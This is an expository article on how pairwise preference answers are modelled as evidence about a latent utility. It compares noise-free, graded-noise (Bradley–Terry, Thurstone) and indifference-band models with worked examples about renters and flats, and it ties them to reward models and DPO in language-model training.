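# Modelling indifference and mistaken answers in pairwise preference elicitation

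## How an answer to "A or B?" becomes evidence about a person's utility

Preference elicitation means finding out what a person values by asking questions and drawing inferences from the answers. The most common type is the pairwise question, which asks which of two options the person prefers. Market researchers ask it about products, designers of recommender systems about cars and rental apartments, and developers of language models about chatbot responses. *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (Vayanos, Ye and colleagues, 2020) describes a higher-stakes use, showing how pairwise questions could help a Los Angeles agency choose its policy for allocating housing. More than 66,000 people are homeless there on any given night, and 22,769 housing units became available in a year.

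Most people can say which of two things they prefer even when they could not put a number on either. But each answer is only an A or a B, so it carries little information, and it can mislead. The person may not care which option they get and pick one because the form requires it, or they may care but answer wrongly because they rushed or misread a line. A system that learns from such answers needs a rule for how a person's values produce their answers, and what it infers depends on how that rule treats indifference and mistakes.

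### From hidden utility to an answer

Suppose someone is choosing between two flats. Flat A costs £900 a month and is 50 minutes from work. Flat B costs £1,200 and is 20 minutes away.

A model of this person starts with a latent utility: a number u(x) for each option x that represents how much the person values it, "latent" because nobody observes it. The usual simple form is a weighted sum of attributes. Viappiani and Boutilier (2020), in *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets*, give the example of a car, whose utility is one weight times its fuel economy, plus another times its engine size, plus a third times its colour. For the flats, let

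u(x) = −(rent) − v × (minutes of commute),

where v is what one minute less of commuting is worth to the person, in pounds a month. Rent has a weight of one, which puts utility in pounds. That is only a choice of units. Wei, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility*, fix the scale by making the weights add up to one instead.

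The choice depends on the utility difference, d = u(A) − u(B). Flat A saves £300 but adds 30 minutes, so d = 300 − 30v, where v is the value in pounds that the person places on a minute. Someone who values a minute at £4 is £180 better off in flat A, and someone who values it at £16 is £180 worse off. At £10 a minute, the two flats have equal utility.

None of this requires people to have such numbers in mind. Viappiani and Boutilier call the utility view a "methodological convenience" and acknowledge that people find their own utilities hard to assess and often construct preferences while deciding.

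The next ingredient is a response model, the rule that gives the probability of each possible answer for each utility difference. One can read it in two directions. With v fixed, it predicts what the person will answer. Once the answer is in, the same formula tells us how well each candidate v would have predicted it, and in that role it goes by the name of likelihood. Bayes' rule then does the updating: multiply the prior probability of each candidate by its likelihood, and rescale so that the results add up to one. For the answer "A",

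P(v | "A") = P("A" | v) × P(v) / Σ P("A" | v′) × P(v′),

where the sum runs over all the candidates v′. The resulting distribution is the posterior.

Suppose that v is £4, £8, £12 or £16, each with prior probability 0.25, and that the person answers "A". The table compares two response models. In the noise-free model, the person always picks the option with the higher utility. In the graded-noise model, the person can make mistakes, with a probability that falls steadily as the utility difference grows. The graded-noise numbers come from the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of this kind.

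| v (£ per minute) | d (£) | Noise-free: P("A") | Noise-free: posterior | Graded noise: P("A") | Graded noise: posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 180 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.48 |
| 8 | 60 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| 12 | −60 | 0 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| 16 | −180 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

After this answer, both models put more probability on the low values of v. They differ in the last two rows, where one leaves a little probability and the other leaves none.

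### The noise-free update and what one slip does to it

Under the noise-free model, an answer rules out every utility that disagrees with it and leaves the relative probabilities of the others unchanged. With one unknown weight, the answer cuts the line of possible values at a point and removes one side. With several weights, the cut is a flat boundary through a higher-dimensional region. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (2026) states this rule for a learner that infers a reward from a teacher's comparisons, where a noiseless teacher's preference restricts the weights to a half-space.

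This method is appealing because it is fast. If v lies somewhere between £0 and £20 and each question halves the remaining range, ten questions narrow it to a range of about two pence. Learning is slower with many attributes, but Wei and colleagues prove that their version of the method still shrinks the remaining region by a fixed proportion with every round of questions. Robots can also learn this way. The slides for Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* describe a simulated car that drives erratically before any comparisons, keeps to its lane after 30 and avoids collisions after 70.

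The guarantee that Wei and colleagues give depends on their explicit assumption that the person responds without error and the modeller observes the response correctly. Suppose the renter's true v is £12, so flat B is the better choice by £60, but they misread the commute and answer "A". The update rules out every value above £10, including the true one. The system then splits the remaining range by asking about two flats with a break-even point of £5. The renter answers correctly this time, picking the shorter commute, and the system infers that v lies between £5 and £10. The next break-even points are £7.50 and £8.75, and the renter correctly picks the shorter commute each time. These answers move the estimate towards £10, but it can't go any higher because the first update ruled out those values.

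*Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves the general result that if a batch of answers contains a single false one, the cut from that batch removes the true reward, and no later set of candidates contains it. *Bayesian preference elicitation for multiobjective combinatorial optimization* (Bourdache, Perny and Spanjaard, 2020) makes the related criticism that methods that only narrow the range give people no opportunity to revise an opinion.

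Worse, the mistake may never be discovered. A contradiction would expose it, but an efficient questioner avoids questions that could produce one. Viappiani and Boutilier point out that a popular strategy, comparing the current best recommendation with its strongest rival, cannot lead to inconsistencies, because the rival is always the best option under some utility not yet ruled out. This is an advantage when the respondent makes no errors, but it means that whatever the renter above says next, some wrong value of v will fit their answers.

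In the graded-noise column of the table, by contrast, £12 still has a probability of 0.13 after the slip. If we ask the same question twice more and treat the answers as independent given v, two honest "B" answers raise that probability to 0.59, well ahead of £8 at 0.22. The probability can recover because the likelihood was small but never zero, whereas a probability of zero stays zero whatever it is multiplied by.

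Another option is to make the cutting method more cautious. Xie and colleagues set an upper limit on the share of false answers in a batch and cut conservatively enough to allow for that many. *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall* (2026) similarly allows a fixed share of all the comparisons to be mistaken. Neither approach needs a probability for each error, but someone must choose the limit. The original problem returns if the limit is too low, and each answer removes less than it could if the limit is too high.

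### When the person has no preference

The noise-free rule cannot sensibly handle the answer "they're the same to me". Taken literally, the answer means d = 0, which puts v at exactly £10. This is far too precise, because a renter whose v is £9.80 gains £6 a month from flat A and might well call the two flats equal. Discarding the answer loses the information that v is probably near £10. If the interviewer insists on a letter, the renter may as well toss a coin, and the update then rules out half the range based on the toss.

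Many surveys use a forced choice, which allows only "A" or "B". The three-answer format adds "equal", and Guo and Sanner (2010) use it in the elicitation system they describe in *Real-time Multiattribute Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Pairwise Comparison Queries*. Some studies also let people say that they cannot compare the options. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of short clips of simulated robots and Atari games, and let them prefer either clip, call the two equally good, or say that they could not compare them. The study counted "equally good" as half a vote for each clip and left "cannot compare" answers out of the data.

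*Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) uses a runaway trolley to distinguish indifference from conflict. A person asked whether the trolley should spare an old sandwich or a plastic bag is indifferent, because they have no reason to favour either. If the choice is between their mother and a thousand other people, they may be in conflict, with powerful reasons on both sides and no way to settle between them. Indecision, meaning declining to pick either option for any reason, covers both cases, and a forced choice hides both.

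The answer format determines which answers are possible, and the response model assigns each of them a probability. A researcher who thinks people can be indifferent can still use forced choices, but must then specify how an indifferent person answers, perhaps by picking at random or by taking whichever option is on the left. If the format allows three answers, the model needs three probabilities for every value of d, and they must add up to one.

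### The same question in language-model training

Developers of language models collect pairwise answers on a large scale by asking people which of two responses to a prompt is better. They fit a reward model, a network that scores each response, so that differences in score predict people's choices. They then train the language model to produce high-scoring responses. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduces DPO, a method that trains the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without a separate reward model. In DPO, a response's implied reward depends on how much more probable it is under the trained model than under the original.

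The scores serve as latent utilities, and the usual response model is again Bradley–Terry. A rater's careless click therefore causes the same problem as a careless answer about flats.

### Symbols, and four explanations of noise

The indifference band is the range of utility differences, from −ε to ε, within which the model treats the person as indifferent. If the renter ignores differences of up to £30 a month, then ε = 30, and an answer of "equal" means v is between £9 and £11. The contamination rate, λ, is the probability that an answer comes from a process unrelated to the utility, such as picking at random. With two possible answers, random picking at rate λ has the same effect as a flip probability of λ/2, where a flip records the opposite of the answer the person intended. The precision, β, is how sharply the probability of choosing the better option rises with the utility difference.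 The graded-noise columns of the table use β = 1/60 per pound.

Papers use these letters differently, and ε is the most likely to cause confusion. Guo and Sanner use it for the half-width of the band. *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall* uses it for the largest share of answers that may be wrong, and Bourdache and colleagues use it for random noise on the utility difference. So "ε = 0.1" can describe a person who overlooks small differences or a person who gets one question in ten wrong, and their answers need different corrections. The meaning of β also varies. Viappiani and Boutilier use it for a constant probability of error and write precision as γ. In Guo and Sanner's system it measures the spread of the noise, so a larger β means less precision. In DPO it sets how strongly training keeps the language model close to its starting point.

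Researchers explain noisy answers in four main ways. The first is that people make mistakes only because the options are close in utility, so mistakes become steadily rarer as the difference grows. The second is that a person is indifferent when the utility difference is below some threshold and has a definite preference when it is above. The third is that some answers do not reflect the utility at all, because people slip, lose attention or click at random even when one option is clearly better. The fourth is that people hesitate and reverse their answers because their values conflict or their preferences change, so a single fixed utility leaves out part of what they are expressing.

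## The view that error comes only from options being close

People who compare two weights in their hands rarely make a mistake if one is twice as heavy as the other. If the weights differ by a few grams, they sometimes judge the lighter one to be heavier, and may change their answer on a second try. The oldest account of noisy preferences treats values the same way. A person has a stable utility for each option but senses it imprecisely, so the closer the two utilities are, the more often the person answers wrongly.

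*Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (Chen and Liu, 2026) cites measurements showing that people are about 75–85% consistent when choosing between risky options. A noise-free model cannot explain this inconsistency, but graded noise explains it with one extra parameter.

### From a random disturbance to a formula

Suppose that each time the question comes up, the person's impression of option A is u(A) + e_A and their impression of option B is u(B) + e_B. The two e terms are random disturbances, and the person picks whichever option makes the better impression at that moment. They therefore answer "A" when e_B − e_A is less than d, which gives

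P("A") = P(e_B − e_A < d).

Economists call this a random utility model. The only remaining choice is the distribution of the disturbances.

The psychologist L. L. Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), used the normal distribution. If the disturbances are independent and normal with mean zero and standard deviation s, their difference is normal with standard deviation s√2. So

P("A") = Φ(βd), with β = 1/(s√2),

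where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry (1952) instead gave each option a positive worth w and set the probability that A wins at w(A) / (w(A) + w(B)). Li and Xu (2026), in *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model*, write that Duncan Luce later derived this rule from axioms about choice, and that Daniel McFadden showed it also follows from random utility if the disturbances have a Gumbel distribution. The Gumbel distribution is a lopsided bell curve for which the probability of a value below x is exp(−exp(−x/σ)), where σ sets the spread.

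The derivation is short. Hold e_A fixed at some value x. Option A wins if e_B is below x + d, which has probability exp(−t × exp(−d/σ)), where t stands for exp(−x/σ). As e_A varies, t follows an exponential distribution with mean one. Averaging over t gives

∫ exp(−t × (1 + exp(−d/σ))) dt = 1 / (1 + exp(−d/σ)),

with the integral running from zero to infinity. Writing β for 1/σ produces the logistic form of the Bradley–Terry model:

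P("A") = 1 / (1 + exp(−βd)).

The odds in favour of A are exp(βd), and an option's worth is exp(βu). Chen and Liu describe the Gumbel assumption as an approximation to the normal with slightly heavier tails, which allow for more aberrant answers. The two models are hard to tell apart in the middle of the range.

### Indifference and mistakes on a single curve

The table shows the logistic probabilities. The second column converts βd into pounds for the renter choosing between flats, using the earlier precision of 1/60 per pound. The last column gives the error rate under the normal model, scaled so that both curves have the same slope at zero.

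| βd | d (£) | Logistic: picks the better option | Logistic: picks the worse option | Normal: picks the worse option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.500 (options equal) | 0.500 (options equal) | 0.500 (options equal) |
| 1 | 60 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0.265 |
| 2 | 120 | 0.881 | 0.119 | 0.105 |
| 6 | 360 | 0.9975 | 0.0025 | 0.00009 |

A βd of 2 is realistic. At that value, someone picks the better option 88% of the time and gives the same answer twice on about 79% of repeated questions, which is within the range that Chen and Liu cite.

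Indifference is the point d = 0 on this curve, where the person is equally likely to pick either option, and the probability changes smoothly on both sides of it. For the renter who gains only £6 a month from the cheaper flat, βd is 0.1, and they pick that flat 52.5% of the time. An observer would need about 1,600 independent repetitions for that rate to be two standard errors from an even split. A defender of graded noise can therefore explain why people often seem not to care without adding a separate state of not caring. However, the basic model does not allow the answer "equal" and needs an extension to handle ties.

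The probability of a mistake follows the same curve and approaches zero as d grows. Chen and Liu attribute the disturbance to limited attention, mood and imperfect perception of the question, among other things. The model therefore covers carelessness as well as difficulty in telling close options apart, but it assumes that carelessness also causes fewer mistakes when d is large.

An early experiment found the gradual rise in acceptance rates that this view predicts. In *An Experimental Measurement of Utility* (1951), Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee repeatedly offered Harvard students and National Guardsmen the same small bets on a version of poker played with dice. Participants could risk five cents for a chance to win a larger sum. They accepted more often as the prize rose, but did not switch from always refusing to always accepting at a single prize. Mosteller and Nogee took the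 prize that a person accepted half the time as that person's point of indifference, and used it to work out the person's utility for money.

This result is hard to reconcile with a noise-free chooser who has a fixed cut-off. It is weaker evidence about where the noise comes from, because a sharp cut-off that drifted between sessions would also produce a gradual curve. A gradual rise also doesn't show that errors eventually disappear, since a curve can rise smoothly and still level off at 97%.

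### Why precision and the scale of utility cannot be separated

In both formulas, β and d appear only as a product, so if every utility doubles and β halves, every choice probability stays the same. It is therefore impossible to tell from choices alone whether a person cares a great deal and answers sloppily or cares less and answers carefully. The zero point of the utilities is also arbitrary, because adding a constant to every utility leaves all the differences, and so all the predictions, unchanged (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026, *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*).

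The usual remedy is to fix the scale by convention, for example by giving rent a weight of one so that the renter's utility is in pounds. For the original pair of flats, βd = 300β − 30βv. Answers to questions that mix rent and minutes in different proportions identify β and βv, and dividing βv by β gives v, the trade-off between money and time that a recommendation needs. These answers don't support comparisons between people, because if one renter has twice the β of another, the first may answer more consistently, or a pound may matter twice as much to them.

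A modeller can fix the scale of utility or fix β, but fixing both assumes a particular level of noise in the person's answers. Li and Xu set σ to one in their standard examples and let the utility weights take whatever size fits. Chen and Liu make utility run from zero to one and estimate σ from the answers. To test the effect of also fixing σ at a wrong value, they simulated a person with a σ of 10. When they fixed σ at 1 or 100, the error in the estimates barely changed as the number of answers rose to 5,000, but it fell steadily when they estimated σ along with the utility.

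### What a simple model makes possible

Graded noise adds at most one parameter to the utility and makes the utility easy to fit. The log-likelihood of an answer "A" is −log(1 + exp(−βd)). Its second derivative with respect to βd is −p(1 − p), which is negative everywhere, where p is the probability of "A". If the utility is a weighted sum of attributes, βd is linear in the unknown weights (after multiplying them by β), so the log-likelihood of the whole data set is concave, and a search can't get stuck at a local maximum that is not the global one. According to the Stanford slides, fitting the utility is then ordinary logistic regression on the differences in attributes, which any statistics package can do.

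For questions with two options and a constant spread of noise, normal disturbances also allow such a convenient formulation, because log Φ is concave too. Chen and Liu's warning that normal disturbances generally rule it out is therefore too pessimistic for this case, where the logistic model's advantage is mainly its simpler formula.

The same approach works when the utility is a curve of unknown shape. Chen and Liu study von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, the standard theory of choice under risk, in which each sum of money y has a utility u(y) and a gamble is worth the average of u over its possible outcomes. They assume that u rises with money, flattens out as a risk-averse person's would, and is never too steep. They estimate its height at each of the N payoffs that appear in the questions and join these points with straight lines. Finding the best fit is still a convex optimisation problem,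 and with K answers to sufficiently varied questions the error shrinks in proportion to √(N/K). If the questions are only variations on the same one, the error may not shrink to zero however many answers are collected.

Their simulations show the limits of this kind of guarantee. With a σ of 10 and utilities between zero and one, βd can never exceed 0.1, so the simulated person picks the better gamble at most 52.5% of the time. In one example, they choose a 45% chance of $3,800 over a 30% chance of $42,500 plus a 40% chance of $50,200 on 49% of tries, although the second gamble is better for anyone who likes money. Real people are far more consistent. In another simulation, with 200 payoffs, the largest error in estimating u/σ was still 0.154 after 1,000 well-varied questions, even though the true value never exceeds 0.1. The method does converge, but at this level of noise it needs far more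 than 1,000 answers. These tests also cannot show how the method handles a mistaken answer to an obvious question, because no utility difference in them is large relative to the noise.

Li and Xu study how many answers are needed for an estimate to exist. If some set of weights predicts every answer correctly, raising β always improves the fit, so the best-fitting β is infinite. This often happens with small data sets. Li and Xu prove that above a certain number of answers, the estimate very probably exists, is unique and has bounded error. Ignoring logarithmic factors, that number grows with the number of unknown weights to the power of 1.5, with the unevenness of the questionnaire, and with the cube of the largest odds, exp(βd), on any question.

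Li and Xu illustrate the problem with a survey in which staff and students at the University of California, Davis compared flights by price, carbon emissions, departure airport and whether the flight was non-stop. They fitted a model with 24 weights to the real answers, rescaled it and simulated new answers from it. With 24 to 48 answers, a finite estimate almost never existed. With about 192, one nearly always existed, but its typical error was still well above the theoretical minimum. A standard correction that keeps the estimate finite did much better with small samples.

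The cubed term makes the guarantee much weaker for questionnaires that include obvious questions. If the largest βd rises from 2 to 6, the sufficient number of answers grows by a factor of about 160,000. This is a worst-case bound, and Li and Xu's simulations needed fewer answers. But the flight simulation capped βd at 3, and every simulated answer came from the model that the researchers then fitted. The theorems also assume that answers come from the fitted model, so they show how quickly the method learns from people who answer that way.

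### What happens when an answer contradicts a large difference

The logistic model makes strong predictions about pairs that nobody has been asked to compare, because odds multiply along a chain of options. If a person picks A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, the model predicts that they will pick A over C 88% of the time. After six such steps, the predicted odds are 403 to 1. A researcher can therefore measure only choices between neighbouring options and end up almost certain about pairs that are far apart.

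Pukdee and colleagues examine what fitting a Bradley–Terry model recovers when the real choice probabilities violate its assumptions. They prove that, with unlimited data, training finds the Bradley–Terry probabilities closest to the real ones on average, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. The learned scores therefore depend partly on which comparisons someone chose to collect.

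A single answer can also distort the estimates most when the pair is distant. Under the logistic model, an answer that contradicts a utility difference of size d has a log-likelihood of −log(1 + exp(βd)), which is close to −βd once βd is large. It is about −6 at βd = 6 and −12 at βd = 12. Under the normal model, the log-likelihood falls roughly with the square of d. With the slopes matched as in the table, it is about −9 and −31 at the same two points.

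Suppose a system is deciding whether a renter values a minute at £4 or £16. It first asks about a flat that saves £80 and adds 5 minutes. This flat is better by £60 at £4 a minute, and the options are equal at £16, so each choice of this flat favours £4 by 0.73 to 0.50. The system then asks about a flat that saves £480 and adds 30 minutes, which is better by £360 at £4 a minute and again equal at £16. If the renter values a minute at £4 but clicks on the wrong flat, the logistic model treats the answer as favouring £16 by about 200 to 1, which cancels out about 14 of the earlier answers. Under the normal model, the same click cancels out about 23.

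If β is also unknown, the fit can account for the slip by lowering β, but the model then underestimates accuracy on less obvious questions. Suppose people get 2% of the obvious questions wrong, rather than the 0.25% in the table. Matching that rate means cutting β by about a third, and the model then predicts 66% correct answers on the £60 question when the true figure is 73%.

Defenders of graded noise can reply that a difference is large only according to the fitted utility, and that a surprising answer may be a sign that the utility is wrong. This is reasonable when the answer reflects what the person values, and it is why their models give surprising answers so much weight. They can also let the noise vary from question to question, as Chen and Liu report that David Buschena and David Zilberman did for risky choices. A confusing question can then have a low β even if a lot is at stake.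 But someone has to specify in advance which questions are confusing, and a stray click can still happen on a clear one. Capping the penalty for a contradiction instead requires assuming that a small share of answers has nothing to do with the utility.

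## The view that small differences fall within a band of indifference

On the view that small differences fall within a band of indifference, people have no preference between options whose rents differ by a penny. They prefer one only when the difference passes a threshold. Under graded noise, by contrast, even a penny slightly changes the odds of choosing each option.

### Luce's coffee cups

Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, gave this view its mathematical form. In his example, now the usual illustration, someone prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. There are 401 cups, the first with one cube and each later cup with a hundredth of a cube more than the one before, so the last has five. The drinker cannot taste a difference of a hundredth of a cube, so they are indifferent between each cup and the next, but they prefer the first cup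 to the last.

Standard utility theory rules this out. If indifference means equal utility, 400 indifferences in a row mean that the first and last cups have equal utility too. Luce dropped the assumption that indifference is transitive, meaning that it carries over along a chain, but kept preference transitive.

He called the resulting pattern of preferences a semiorder. Suzuki (2010), in *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic*, gives the usual definition, which has three rules:

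- No option beats itself.
- If W beats X and Y beats Z, then W beats Z or Y beats X.
- If W beats X and X beats Y, then any other option Z either loses to W or beats Y.

The third rule reflects the fact that two clear preferences in a row span more than two thresholds, so no option can be within one threshold of both ends. Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes later proved that, with finitely many options, preferences obey these rules exactly when some utility function u and some positive ε satisfy

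the person prefers x to y if and only if u(x) > u(y) + ε.

Luce's version let the just noticeable difference change with the level of utility. The later theorem's constant ε loses no generality as long as the modeller can stretch the utility scale until every threshold has the same length. The modeller loses that freedom when something else fixes the scale, as pounds do for the renter's utility. A constant ε of £30 then assumes that a renter's threshold is £30 for both a £900 flat and a £3,000 flat. By contrast, the smallest change that people notice in weights and lights tends to grow with the size of the stimulus.

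The coffee example is a thought experiment about taste. A renter can see the difference between £900 and £906 and not care about it. A band can represent differences that people can't detect or ones they don't care about, but a threshold from a tasting experiment is little guide to how wide the band should be for rents.

Graded noise can also explain the cups. Suppose βd between the first and last cups is 6, so that the drinker picks the first 99.75% of the time. If the utility falls evenly, each step has a βd of 0.015, and the drinker picks the less sugary neighbour 50.4% of the time. Telling that apart from a coin toss would take about 70,000 tastings. Horan (2018) mentions in *Threshold Luce Rules* that Luce himself used thresholds on the choice probability to define preference in a 1959 book. If "prefers" means "picks more than 75% of the time", a preference requires a βd above 1.1, and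 indifference becomes intransitive even though the underlying curve is smooth. Intransitive indifference is therefore weak evidence for a band. The two views' predictions differ more clearly when people can answer "equal".

### One update with a hard band

Guo and Sanner use the simplest possible band, in which the person always answers "A" if d is greater than ε, "equal" if d is between −ε and ε, and "B" if d is less than −ε. They chose it because none of the existing extensions of the Bradley–Terry model that allow ties gave them an update they could compute with a simple formula.

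Suppose the system's prior for d is a normal distribution with mean zero and variance one, and ε is 0.5. The answer "equal" keeps the part of the bell curve between −0.5 and 0.5 and removes the rest. The part that remains had a prior probability of 2Φ(0.5) − 1 = 0.38. Its mean is zero and its variance is

1 − 2εφ(ε) / (2Φ(ε) − 1) = 0.08,

where φ(ε) is the height of the standard normal curve at ε. The answer "A" keeps the part above 0.5, which had a prior probability of 0.31. Its mean is m = φ(ε) / (1 − Φ(ε)) = 1.14, and its variance is 1 + εm − m² = 0.27.

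| Model | Answer | Prior probability | Posterior mean of d | Posterior variance of d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard band, ε = 0.5 | "A" | 0.31 | 1.14 | 0.27 |
| Hard band, ε = 0.5 | "equal" | 0.38 | 0 | 0.08 |
| Hard band, ε = 0.5 | "B" | 0.31 | −1.14 | 0.27 |
| No band, no noise | "A" | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.36 |

"Equal" is the most informative answer here because it confines d to a short interval. "A" is also more informative than it would be without a band, since the person would have said "equal" if A were only slightly better. The remaining variance of d, averaged over the three answers, is 0.20, compared with 0.36 for a noise-free choice between A and B.

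These gains depend on the band having sharp edges at known positions. As with the noise-free rule, a single mistaken answer can permanently rule out the true utility.

### How Guo and Sanner's system carries out the update

A real system has many unknown weights and asks many questions. Each answer makes one or two flat cuts through the space of possible weights. Under the hard band as Guo and Sanner define it, the exact posterior is a single normal distribution restricted to the region inside all the cuts, although they describe it as a mixture of truncated normal distributions whose number of components grows exponentially with the number of questions. The posterior's means and variances have no simple formula once several cuts cross at different angles, so the system needs an approximation.

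The system uses an approximation from TrueSkill, a method for rating players of games from wins, losses and draws. After each answer, it replaces the truncated curve with a normal curve that has the same mean and variance, a step called moment matching. In the example, the answer "A" leaves a normal distribution with mean 1.14 and variance 0.27.

This approximation makes it easier to recover from a mistaken answer than the exact update does. The exact update rules out values of d below 0.5 after the answer "A", but the lower tail of the new curve gives them a probability of 0.11. Later answers can then move the estimate back below 0.5.

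Guo and Sanner's system also tolerates some mistaken answers because it keeps TrueSkill's normal disturbance on every attribute weight, with a standard deviation of one. If two options have two attributes each and none in common, the four disturbances add a variance of four to d. The disturbances therefore slightly smooth the edges of the band in the likelihood that the system uses for its updates, but the system ignores them when it chooses questions.

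A third feature, which has a larger effect, is that the system stores a separate mean and variance for each weight but no correlations between weights. Guo and Sanner acknowledge that this is a strong assumption. The answer "equal" is mostly information about a correlation, because it means that option A's weights add up to nearly the same total as option B's. If d depends on four weights, each with a prior variance of 0.25, the answer "equal" reduces the variance of each weight only to 0.19. Calculating d from the four separate weights then gives a variance of 0.77, when the exact answer is 0.08. As a result, the system assigns a probability of only 0.43 to d being within the band, even though the person has just said that it is.

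### What the simulated users tested

Simulated users answered all the questions in Guo and Sanner's test. The options came from three sets: 20 artificial items, 120 real personal computers and 506 entries from a data set on Boston housing. In one version of the test, each possible value of each attribute, such as a particular brand of processor, received a random utility between 1 and 100. The system used ε = 10 throughout.

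By design, the simulated users did not follow the system's response model. They answered "equal" with probability exp(−|d|), and otherwise chose by the Bradley–Terry rule with a precision of one. This is equivalent to a person whose threshold changes with every question and averages one. When d is 5, such a user answers "A" 98.7% of the time, and the system interprets that answer as meaning d is above 10.

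On all three sets, each additional question chosen by the best practical strategy reduced the expected loss from a poor recommendation, averaged over 20 trials. Guo and Sanner concluded that their approach was robust to noise and to a mismatched response model.

The evidence supports the second claim better than the first. For two random items that differ on three attributes, d is within the system's band about 11% of the time, but the simulated user says "equal" only about 1% of the time, so the system coped with a band that was far too wide. Noise was a much easier test. The same user picks the worse item on only about 0.4% of such questions, and these mistakes almost never matter because d is nearly always only a few points when they happen, compared with a typical value of around 70. Guo and Sanner report results for only one value of ε, so we cannot tell from their tests how much the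 band contributed.

### Bands with soft edges

Statisticians had developed smoother versions of the band decades earlier. Each combines graded noise with a tendency to say "equal" when the options are close.

The first comes from *Some aspects of paired-comparison experiments* (1959), a dissertation that led to a paper by W. A. Glenn and H. A. David. It starts from Thurstone's model, with its normal disturbances. The person says "equal" if the sensed difference, rather than the true one, is between −ε and ε. This gives

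P("A") = Φ(β(d − ε)),
P("B") = Φ(β(−d − ε)),
P("equal") = Φ(β(d + ε)) − Φ(β(d − ε)).

P. V. Rao and L. L. Kupper did the same with the logistic curve in 1967. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, explain the reasoning, which was that some judges cannot sense small differences, so the model needs a threshold of perception. If w is an option's Bradley–Terry worth, exp(βu), and θ = exp(βε), then

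P("A") = w(A) / (w(A) + θw(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(d − ε))),
P("B") = w(B) / (w(B) + θw(A)) = 1 / (1 + exp(β(d + ε))),

and "equal" takes the remaining probability. The curve for "A" is the Bradley–Terry curve shifted to the right by ε. Some robot-learning studies that give people an "About Equal" button use the same formula.

Roger Davidson's 1970 model has no threshold. It makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two worths, √(w(A)w(B)), so the three answers have relative weights of

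"A" : "equal" : "B" = exp(βd/2) : δ : exp(−βd/2),

where δ controls how common ties are. Dividing each weight by their sum gives the probability. Chen and colleagues write 2ν for δ.

*A General Pairwise Comparison Model for Extremely Sparse Networks* (2020) distinguishes the last two models by how they treat the ordered answers "B", "equal" and "A". Rao and Kupper place two cut-offs on a single sensed difference, while Davidson sets the odds between neighbouring answers. When δ is 2, Davidson's model also describes a person who makes two independent Bradley–Terry judgements, each with half the precision, and says "equal" whenever the two disagree, so a person can produce realistic ties without having any threshold.

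In the table below, each model predicts that people answer "equal" half the time when d = 0. This means θ = 3 for Rao–Kupper and δ = 2 for Davidson. Before the band is added, the normal curve has the same slope at zero as the logistic curve.

| βd | "Equal" under Glenn–David | "Equal" under Rao–Kupper | "Equal" under Davidson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
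| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| 6 | 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.09 |

The choice between Rao and Kupper's model and Davidson's hardly matters for small differences but matters a great deal for large ones. Suppose a system is deciding between d = 0 and βd = 6, and the person answers "equal". That answer favours d = 0 by about 76 to 1 under Rao and Kupper's model, but by only 5.5 to 1 under Davidson's. Someone who presses "equal" to get through a survey faster would therefore distort the system's estimate far more under Rao and Kupper's model. Chen and colleagues find the same difference when they build the two models into DPO. Tied responses push the implied reward difference towards zero under both models, but more strongly under Rao and Kupper's.

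The models also differ on whether ties can safely be discarded. Davidson's model satisfies Luce's choice axiom, which requires the odds of "A" against "B" to equal w(A)/w(B) whether or not a third answer is available. *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties* (Firth, Kosmidis and Turner, 2019) keeps this property while extending the model to choices among more than two items. If the axiom holds, a researcher can drop the ties and fit an ordinary Bradley–Terry model to the other answers, which loses data but doesn't bias the estimates. In Rao and Kupper's model, people withhold their least certain judgements, so the remaining answers favour the higher-utility item more often than the utilities justify. With θ = 3, a true βd of 1 would be estimated as 1.47 after the ties are dropped.

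Christiano and colleagues counted a tie between two video clips as half a win for each, which is also close to Davidson's model. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) states that if every pair appears equally often, Davidson's model ranks the options in the same order as a league table that gives two points for a win and one for a tie.

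As the noise goes to zero with ε fixed, the Glenn–David and Rao–Kupper models turn into the hard band. Davidson's model with a fixed δ does not, because the odds of "A" against "equal" are exp(βd/2)/δ. For any positive d, these odds grow without limit as the precision β increases, so in the limit ties occur only when d = 0. To keep a band of half-width ε, δ has to grow with β as exp(βε/2). The threshold models are therefore the better choice for a researcher who believes that people truly do not care about small differences, while Davidson's suits one who sees "equal" as another product of noise.

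None of these bands accounts for slips on easy questions. With a βd of 6, the Bradley–Terry model gives a 0.25% chance of picking the worse option. Rao and Kupper's model, with θ = 3, lowers this to 0.08%, because a person in doubt could have said "equal". To tolerate such mistakes, a model needs a contamination rate as well as the band.

### How wide is the band?

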